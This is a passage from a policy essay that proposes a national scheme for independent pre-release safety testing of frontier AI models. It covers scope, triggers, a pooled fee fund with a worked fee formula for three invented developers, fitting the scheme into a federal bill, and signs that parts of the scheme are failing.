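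This concern has some merit, and lawmakers have sometimes made the problem worse. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law instead asks an existing agency to consider standards written by others and to rely on IVOs to propose their own methods. A mandate would be easier to defend if it began with a few tests that produce results others can reproduce, such as working jailbreaks.

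Companies also object to duplication. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a proposal in the state senate would require independent evaluations every four months, and suggests that the industry is not united on the subject. A developer that had to satisfy both Massachusetts and Illinois would need four reviews a year, and other states could add more. That would waste money and the time of scarce testers. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar rules, and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law. FRONTIER would go much further and override the state laws.

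To protect trade secrets, Illinois and FRONTIER let a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Those limits are reasonable for model weights, but they slow the auditors down and add days that someone has to pay for.

The objection about delay hardly applies to the existing laws, because none of them delays a release. That is probably part of why they passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A compulsory wait would face much stronger opposition.

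### A model scheme

The following draft is for a national law. Once the wait is over, the developer may release the model even if the report is unfavorable, so this isn't a licensing system. The exception is if the government uses a separate emergency power. Section 8 of FRONTIER, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. **Scope.** The law covers any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, counting all later training. It also covers cheaper models that score close to the best on a short screening test. Every developer that spends more than $20 million a year on AI has to run this screen, which would cost about $36,000 for eight runs of the agent benchmarks priced earlier.
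2. **Trigger.** The full test comes before any outside customer gets access, including in a preview. A shorter one comes before staff use the model widely. A new version needs another full test once its screening score has risen by more than 10% since the last one, or when the developer adds powerful tools, lets customers fine-tune the model or releases its weights.
3. **Fee.** Each developer pays a yearly charge based on its AI spending, plus a share of the price of testing its own models.
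4. **Pooled payment.** The money goes to a fund that neither developers nor testers control. The fund sets the price of a test from the hours it needs and pays the testers. Its fee power has no expiry date, so developers can't bargain over its renewal.
5. **Tester assignment.** The fund draws a qualified tester at random for each danger and keeps the same team for up to three major releases. A developer can object to a tester only for a stated conflict of interest.
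6. **Deadline.** Testers get five weeks from the day they have working access, and one extension of up to four weeks if they find a serious flaw. The clock stops while the developer is late with access or data. If the testers themselves run out of time, the developer may release, but the fund must publish the fact that the test was unfinished and budget for more testers the next year.
7. **Retests.** The price includes two rounds of retesting. A developer that wants another round pays its full cost, about $432,000 at the high estimate, so it has a reason to fix flaws properly the first time.
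8. **Small-firm relief.** Small developers pay less but get the same test. The discount covers two full tests a year, so a company can't send the fund a stream of models that aren't worth testing.
9. **Appeals.** A panel with no income from developers or testers decides disputes within ten business days. A developer pays a disputed fee first and gets a refund if it wins. It can add a written reply to a finding, but only the panel can order a correction or approve a disputed redaction.

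The deadline rule, which lets a release go ahead even if testing is unfinished, is a compromise. If unfinished tests blocked releases, a badly run fund could keep a harmless model off the market for months. But under this rule a shortage of testers weakens the whole scheme, so the fund must be able to raise its rates quickly to attract more of them.

Fines also need to exceed the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a month's wait cost a leading developer $135 million. FRONTIER's ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day would total at most about $30 million over that month, so a developer that cared only about money would break the rule and pay. The fine for releasing early would need to exceed $4.5 million a day for a company of that size. Tying it to worldwide revenue, as Anthropic proposed in June for its own framework, would keep it large enough for the biggest companies without ruining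 the small ones.

### Fees for three developers

The yearly fee F is

**F = r × (S – $50 million) + p × K**

- **S** is the developer's AI spending in the previous year, by FRONTIER's definition. If S is below $50 million, the first part of the fee is zero.
- **r** is a rate that the fund resets every year, here 0.1%.
- **K** is the official price of the tests on the developer's own models that year.
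- **p** is the share of that price that the developer pays. It equals S divided by $5 billion, up to a maximum of 100%.

The table applies this to three invented developers, using the high estimates of $4.3 million for a first test and $3.4 million for each later version.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending (S) | $20 billion | $600 million | $40 million |
| Tests in the year | One new model, three later versions | One new model, one later version | One new model |
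| Price of those tests (K) | $14.5 million | $7.7 million | $4.3 million |
| Share the developer pays (p) | 100% | 12% | 0.8% |
| Charge based on spending | $19.95 million | $550,000 | $0 |
| Charge for its own tests | $14.5 million | $924,000 | $34,400 |
| **Total fee (F)** | **$34.5 million** | **$1.5 million** | **$34,400** |
| Fee as a share of AI spending | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.09% |

Without the discount, the small developer's test would cost almost 11% of its AI spending. The formula also avoids sudden jumps in the fee, since an extra dollar of spending always adds less than a cent. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, a developer with revenue of $499 million owes no audit, while one with $501 million owes a full one.

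If the country had five developers of each size, the fund would collect about $180 million a year. The tests would cost $132.5 million and back-checks another $6.6 million. That would leave about $41 million for new test methods, checks after release, staff and a reserve.

The large developers would provide 96% of the money, and they might reasonably complain that they were paying to test their competitors' models. But a dangerous model from a small company can hurt people just as badly, and a large developer would lose far more than $34.5 million if an untested rival could release a month earlier. Because the fund would depend so heavily on the large developers, the failure of one would cut the fund's income by almost a fifth. A reserve worth six months of testing would give the fund time to reset its rate.

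The medium developer pays the largest share of its spending, mostly because it tests two versions on a much smaller budget. Lowering p would help, but p also discourages developers from requesting expensive tests of low-value models. The small developer pays only 0.8%, which does little to discourage such requests, so the discount needs a limit.

### Fitting the scheme into FRONTIER

Congress could build most of this on FRONTIER with a few changes. The bill would need a payment clause in section 5, authority to charge fees for testing as well as registration, and a rule that the fund assigns the IVO rather than the developer hiring one. It would also have to require an assessment for each major release and let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold. The ban on contingent payment should also cover IVOs but allow rewards for finding flaws.

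Whoever runs the scheme should decide in advance which numbers would show that a part of it is failing.

| Part | How it could fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dangerous models fall below the line | Serious incidents involve models that nobody had to test |
| Trigger | Developers avoid full tests | Many updates stop just short of the 10% limit |
| Fee | Developers hide spending | Reported AI spending falls while computing use rises |
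| Pooled payment | The fund pays too little | Testers withdraw from the pool, or hours per test shrink |
| Tester assignment | Testers still favour developers | Back-checks keep finding serious flaws that the first team missed |
| Deadline | Testers rush | Reports bunch in the last few days, and those models have more problems later |
| Retests | Developers make shallow fixes | Slightly altered versions of old attacks work after release |
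| Small-firm relief | Large companies pose as small ones | Several discounted developers share an owner or a computing budget |
| Appeals | Developers use them to soften reports | The panel removes many findings that later prove correct |

Most of these signs need a year or two of data, and a single bad number may be due to chance. Congress's audit office could publish the figures in the annual market report that FRONTIER already requires, so neither the fund nor the companies that pay for it would be the only judge of how well the scheme works.
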